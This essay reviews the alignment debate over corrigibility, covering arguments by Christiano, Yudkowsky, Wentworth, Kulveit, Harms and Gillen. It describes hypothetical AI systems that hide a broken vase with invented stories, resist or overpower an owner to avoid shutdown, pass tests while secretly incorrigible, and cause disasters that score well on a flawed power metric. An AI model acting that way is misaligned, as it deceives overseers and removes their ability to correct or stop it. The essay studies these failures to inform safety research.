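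Christiano expected this to work even if the AI was wrong about many of the overseer's preferences. The hospital's AI might misjudge how the staff weigh speed against fairness and still predict that they don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky had suggested that this prediction seems easy only to humans. Christiano answered that it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a plan that does, so an AI clever enough to invent such a plan should be able to recognize one. This is a good argument that a capable AI would know what corrigibility requires, but whether it would act on that knowledge depends on whether training has produced an act-based agent.

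He also argued that corrigibility tends to repair itself. Most agents build successors that share their own goals, so a mistake in the goals is passed on. But a corrigible AI with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences knows that the overseer would want it corrected, and helps to correct it. Christiano therefore expected AI systems that start out roughly corrigible to become more so over successive versions, and he called this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

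He admitted that some small changes to a corrigible mind would still make it incorrigible, and that an AI that had learned to be corrigible could fail on unfamiliar inputs. He gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. But he didn't think people needed a formal definition, because an AI could learn to be corrigible while they supervised the individual steps of its reasoning.

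### An AI that believes 51 is prime

In a 2018 comment on Christiano's research, Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole. He doubted that an AI would find this core by learning from human-labelled examples, because he considered deference "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

Yudkowsky's illustration was a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number, although 51 is 3 × 17. It acts on the belief even when doing so is to its disadvantage, and it never corrects the belief or learns to work around it. Otherwise it thinks normally and keeps improving itself. He thought that a fairly short description of such a mind probably exists, but that people who tried to produce one by labelling the right behaviour for a world where 51 is prime would be "swimming uphill". He contrasted this with an ordinary goal such as making paperclips.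 An AI's makers have to supply that goal, because the AI won't find it by studying the world, but good thinking doesn't undermine the goal once the AI has it.

An AI can therefore tend to lose a principle as it gets smarter, even if the principle is simple. Yudkowsky could imagine a person of average intelligence deferring to aliens who eat babies. He found it much harder to imagine someone doing so who was ten times as intelligent, understood the aliens completely, and could rewrite their own mind. He also compared the AI to a person raised with strong religious faith, whose way of weighing evidence would eventually break down if their intelligence kept rising.

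The examples of faith and of 51 have the same weakness as the false sum. They are about beliefs, and deferring to someone doesn't require believing anything untrue. The alien example is better because it is about motives. But a person who meets the baby-eaters already cares about babies, which is why deferring gets harder with reflection. Christiano's agent was supposed to have no such competing concern.

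Yudkowsky also expected what he called "weird squiggles" in anything that a neural network learns from labelled data. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier give an absurd answer, and he thought a powerful AI's own plans would keep producing inputs that cause such errors. Christiano replied that developers would train the AI on those inputs as they came up. He added that the AI wouldn't have to match human judgment precisely, as long as it stayed well away from anything irreversible. He thought the chance was more than one in three that alignment methods would keep working on stronger systems without much new effort, and believed Yudkowsky put it below one in ten. Christiano also wanted to prepare for the possibility that every new system would need fresh work.

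### Obedient children and edited programs

In the comments on the Ngo dialogue, a reader and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, tried to explain why the two sides had such different intuitions. They took Yudkowsky to believe that corrigibility is much more complex than deception and makes an AI less effective. On this view, an effective AI learns to deceive without being taught, because deception is useful for almost any goal, while a corrigible AI has to make many fine distinctions between good and bad ways of influencing people. They took Ngo and Shah to believe that training data reflects human preferences throughout, so an AI would at least learn that people don't want to die or be manipulated.

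They suggested that Yudkowsky was thinking of computer programs. If someone writes a short program that maximizes expected utility and then tries to make it corrigible, they won't know what to add, and the addition would probably be far longer than the original program. Ngo and Shah seemed to be thinking of people. An adult can choose to be corrigible, and might well if loving but strict parents raised them to be.

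Kokotajlo and the reader thought Yudkowsky would answer that humans are too stupid to be a guide, and that crude training may work on an AI of similar ability but would stop working as the AI got smarter. Another commenter doubted that humans are an example. They asked whether anyone in history had stayed obedient without a constant reward, such as safety or social standing. Someone who obeys to gain status will stop when obeying no longer brings it, which makes them more like the deceptive AI than the corrigible one. The commenter conceded that people probably have inborn drives for survival and status, so an AI without them might be easier to train.

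Shah confirmed that they had described his view correctly. He added that developers might build a planner that mostly uses actions from a single field, rather than one that considers every possible action. Neither comparison settles the matter. The example of children makes corrigibility seem less unnatural for a mind, but nobody has raised a child who became vastly more intelligent than their parents.

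### A contest to list the principles

In the top-rated comment on "AGI Ruin", a reader said that many other people could have written such a list. Yudkowsky responded in June 2022 with *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He asked readers to write design principles for a limited AI that would carry out one task without destroying the world, and to do so before he published his own a day or so later. A "tag" is one instalment of a collaborative online story. Yudkowsky's, about 2,000 words written in an afternoon, described a planet called dath ilan whose inhabitants keep plans for such an AI in case of an emergency. He said that, as far as he knew, he had invented all but two of the existing principles of this kind.

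A reader reposted his list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Kulveit wrote 15 points in about 40 minutes, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, spent two or three hours on his list. The three overlap a good deal:

| Aim | Yudkowsky | Wentworth | Kulveit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the task | Bound it in space, time, knowledge and effort | Don't affect or reason about anything outside a small region of space and time | Penalize the AI for acquiring resources |
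| Limit the search | Take an adequate solution and stop looking | Use no more optimization or computation than the task needs | Make every step of computation cost something |
| Handle people safely | Don't model other minds in detail | Keep the user and other people outside the region the AI reasons about | Use a model of what people approve of |
| Keep the thinking readable | Think in concepts the operators could describe briefly | Make plans and reasoning understandable to people | Have a separate system translate the AI's reasoning |
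| Make failure survivable | Put off switches in every machine and plan | Stop at the first problem and explain it | Add tripwires and fast outside watchdogs |

Several of these principles are meant to stop an AI from taking a harmless instruction to an extreme. Yudkowsky used the example of an enchanted broom that someone tells to fill a cauldron. The broom may flood the workshop trying to be certain that the cauldron is full, unless the person also specifies how long it must stay full and that being 99.9 percent sure is as good as 99.99. An AI can also take the safeguards themselves to an extreme. If told to cure a patient's cancer while affecting the world as little as possible, it might make sure that the patient dies afterwards, because a survivor would go on to change more things.

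Wentworth warned that his principles contradict one another. For example, an AI can't avoid accidental effects on distant places without reasoning about those places, which another of his principles forbids. He wanted the AI to report an error whenever it hit such a contradiction, and he expected that a system built this way would at first be useful only for showing its makers where they were confused. He also wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's "corrigibility" was a single concept.

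Kulveit suggested, among other things, an AI that ultimately wants not to exist and whose simplest way to achieve this is to finish its task. A critic replied that a strong AI might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild the AI. Someone else defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who hopes that the students will one day manage alone. The comparison describes an attractive attitude but doesn't identify a goal that would produce it.

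The last item on Yudkowsky's own list, unlike the rest, was about whether an AI could understand corrigibility as one compact idea, well enough to invent safeguards that its makers had forgotten. In the story, nobody thinks it wise to build this into an AI in a hurry, because people who could trust an AI with something so deep should be building a better kind of AI. Yudkowsky had made a related argument before 2017, that an AI with such a principle might behave well while it was weak, then reconsider the principle when it became more intelligent and do something extreme. He accepted that there might be a simple principle, but he saw this risk in relying on it, so he preferred many partial safeguards.

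Christiano thought the contest wouldn't prove much and that its result would depend on taste. A reader who compared the three lists afterwards agreed, and found none of them clearly better. The contest shows that people can think of safeguards quickly, but Yudkowsky had already said that ideas like low impact seemed easy to propose and much harder to make work.

### The broken vase

Christiano also thought that a list of corrigible behaviours was the wrong thing to ask for. In the same comment, he gave a reason to think that corrigibility is a distinct property, at least among AI systems that do well by their overseers' judgment. He imagined an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house, and another that its owner tells to switch off:

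| Response | The vase | The order to switch off | How the owner judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the owner | Switches off and shuts down the other systems it was running | Well |
| 2 | Clears up and says nothing | Switches off but leaves the other systems running | Less well |
| 3 | Hides the pieces and denies knowing anything | Stays on and fails to prevent a bad rating | Badly |
| 4 | Buys an identical vase and invents an elaborate story | Stays on and overpowers the owner | At least as well as the first, because the owner notices nothing or can't object |

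Small attempts to mislead or resist the owner get worse ratings because the owner notices them and tries to regain control, but a large enough attempt succeeds and gets a top rating. The highly rated behaviours therefore fall into two groups with a gap between them. Christiano called the distinction "crisp" because it hardly matters where in the gap someone draws the line. An AI that can already predict people's ratings would need little further training to tell the groups apart.

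Readers asked what use the gap was. One pointed out that behaviour which looks disconnected along a single scale may be connected once the AI can vary many things at once. Christiano conceded that he couldn't define a space in which the two groups were separate, and said that if anyone could, the problem would probably be solved. He still thought that honest work and a successful cover-up earn high ratings for fundamentally different reasons. In his view, anyone who wants to show that corrigibility is unworkable has to dispute that difference, not just say there are too many ways of manipulating people for a definition to cover.

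Christiano's comment answers part of Yudkowsky's case, because it gives a reason to think an AI could easily learn to recognize corrigible behaviour. It gives much less reason to expect the AI to behave that way. Ratings don't favour the first response over the fourth, and may favour the fourth. An AI that changes only by small steps would have to pass through the badly rated behaviour in between, but one that plans a complete cover-up before it acts can skip that behaviour. Christiano himself didn't think developers could rely on training to keep an AI in the corrigible group.

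Another participant used the gap to explain what the lists were for. A good design principle makes the corrigible group harder to leave or the other group harder to reach. Because an elaborate cover-up usually requires many changes to the world, low impact makes the other group harder to reach, though not reliably.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

Harms (2024), who works at MIRI but wrote independently of it, argues in *0. CAST* that corrigibility is one fairly simple property. Harms used to think of it as a collection of desirable properties that were perhaps incompatible with being an agent. In the newer view, a corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and tries to give the people in charge of it, its "principals", the power to fix it. Obedience, openness, low impact and a willingness to shut down all follow from this. Harms wants developers to give an AI this goal and no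 other, hence the name CAST, short for "corrigibility as singular target".

The word "singular" matters because an AI with any second goal has a reason to defend that goal. If the hospital's AI wants a short waiting list for its own sake, staff who try to change its goal become an obstacle. Harms's AI would shorten the list only because the staff had asked it to, and would stop caring about the list when they did. The drawback is that it serves whoever controls it. If its principals ordered a biological weapon, it would check several times that they understood the consequences and then build it. Harms therefore thought it essential that only wise and responsible people control such an AI.

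He shared Christiano's hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers make it fully corrigible. An AI that wants 60 percent paperclips and 40 percent staples will protect both desires, but an AI that mostly wants people to be able to correct it will mostly let them. He disagreed that corrigibility would appear by itself in an AI trained to satisfy people's short-term preferences, and wanted developers to aim for it explicitly. They would train a weak AI on examples of corrigible behaviour, search for situations where it failed, and add those to the training. They would make it more intelligent only after that, slowly, and stop whenever something went wrong.

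This plan answers Yudkowsky's example of the baby-eating aliens if training leaves the AI with no other concerns. Harms didn't assume that it would, and he accepted MIRI's claim that competence pushes against corrigibility. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, later proposed the same objective for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products.

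### Cutting the concept down

In mid-2024, *Simplifying Corrigibility* took the opposite approach. It reduced the five requirements of the 2015 off-switch paper to one, that the AI doesn't resist shutdown or a change to its goals. It argued that making helpers corrigible can be an ordinary goal. Building an uncontrollable successor would be terrible, but so would starting a nuclear war or steering a giant asteroid into the Earth, and nobody would call the asteroid a failure of corrigibility. Developers could deal with all of these by making the AI prefer outcomes that are reversible and close to how things were before.

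The post offered a compromise. As the optimists expect, an AI that wants roughly what people want would give itself most of the properties on the 2022 lists. But as MIRI expects, it would still resist changes to its goals unless someone solved that problem separately.

A reader asked how the AI could avoid manipulating people if its goals were only about how the world ends up. The state of the universe in a hundred years might not show whether the AI had manipulated someone in 2032. The author answered that a preference for low impact would prevent manipulation in the short term, but admitted that the right tools for building one didn't exist yet. The narrower definition makes the remaining problem easier to study, but it moves much of the difficulty into the unsolved problem of building a preference for low impact.

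Another commenter proposed an AI whose only goal is to follow its principal's instructions, so that new instructions redirect it without changing its goal. The author objected that "follow instructions" can mean many things. For example, an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible might arrange to receive trillions of easy ones every second. The commenter thought developers would find such faults while the AI was still weak enough to fix, as Christiano and Harms also hoped.

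### A formula that rewarded ruin

Harms had also tried to turn his idea into mathematics. He wanted a measure of how much power people have over what happens, which the AI would then maximize. In a simplified case where the AI can bring about any outcome it likes, the measure is

power = E[*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))]

Here *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values drawn at random. The function *f* takes a person's real values first and the values their request expresses second, and gives the outcome the AI produces. The formula measures how much better the outcome is, judged by *v*, when the request expresses *v* than when it expresses *v*′. Harms thought an AI could score well only by doing what people asked.

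In November 2025 he reported that he had been wrong. Suppose the hospital's staff are equally likely to want a short list or healthy patients. Getting what *v* favours scores 1, getting the other thing scores 0, and a disaster scores −1 whatever they want:

| What the AI does | Score when *v* and *v*′ are the same | Score when they differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out every request | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
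| Carries out insincere requests and answers sincere ones with a disaster | 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1 |

The second AI gets twice the score. Real people usually ask for what they want, so this AI would cause a disaster almost every time. The fault comes from the minus sign, as it did in Armstrong's original version of utility indifference. Harms noted that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have spotted the problem. He discarded the formula but kept the proposal, which doesn't depend on it. Still, the episode supports MIRI's view that a concept can seem clear to people who can't write it down safely.

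### Does the ravine exist?

At the same time, Harms withdrew part of his argument about nearly corrigible AI. He acknowledged that two minds can behave almost equally well but be built quite differently, so the next improvement might require a new architecture, and a change that large could easily make the AI worse. He credited this point to conversations with Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, with whom he recorded a friendly *AI Corrigibility Debate* that month. Both men consider superintelligence an imminent extinction threat, but Gillen doubted that aiming for corrigibility alone would make an early superintelligence behave any better.

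*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, December 2025) compares developers to engineers who must build a cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They can find and fix every leak, but they need a theory of waves, salt and metal to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. By then, it may have dropped its habit of deferring, as people often drop childhood habits that pleased their parents once they examine them.

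A cooperative AI wouldn't remove the problem, because it, like its makers, can only guess what it will want after such changes. Gillen also considered training the AI slowly through every stage. He objected that an AI that already outperformed people at research could discover that it would rather not be corrigible and still pass the tests. Training against each visible fault might also hide the fault without removing its cause. He concluded that this way of building AGI was "near guaranteed to fail". He based this estimate on imagining faults that no test would reveal, and acknowledged that someone looking for such faults may exaggerate the risk.

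Gillen accepted that MIRI's original idea, an AI that always remembers it may be flawed, is possible in principle. He expected it to be hard to maintain, because the AI would have to stay unsure about some of its own reasoning while becoming confident about nearly everything else. His main argument was that any trait developers have tested only in mild conditions might fail in harsher ones. That argument doesn't require corrigibility to be anti-natural, and it is closer to items 21 and 22 of "AGI Ruin" than to item 23.

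Around the start of 2026, a reader who reviewed Harms's proposal thought it had survived these criticisms. The reader saw little use for a formula under current training methods, and considered the ravine a weaker advantage than Harms had first claimed but still an important one. They thought the lack of useful tests was a problem with how companies train and check AI today, whatever the goal. Their remaining concern was that obedient AI might concentrate too much power in a few hands.

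Harms discussed the proposal in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. According to Wiblin's summary, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. Nobody had built a benchmark, trained a model this way or published a paper testing the idea, and Harms was looking for collaborators.
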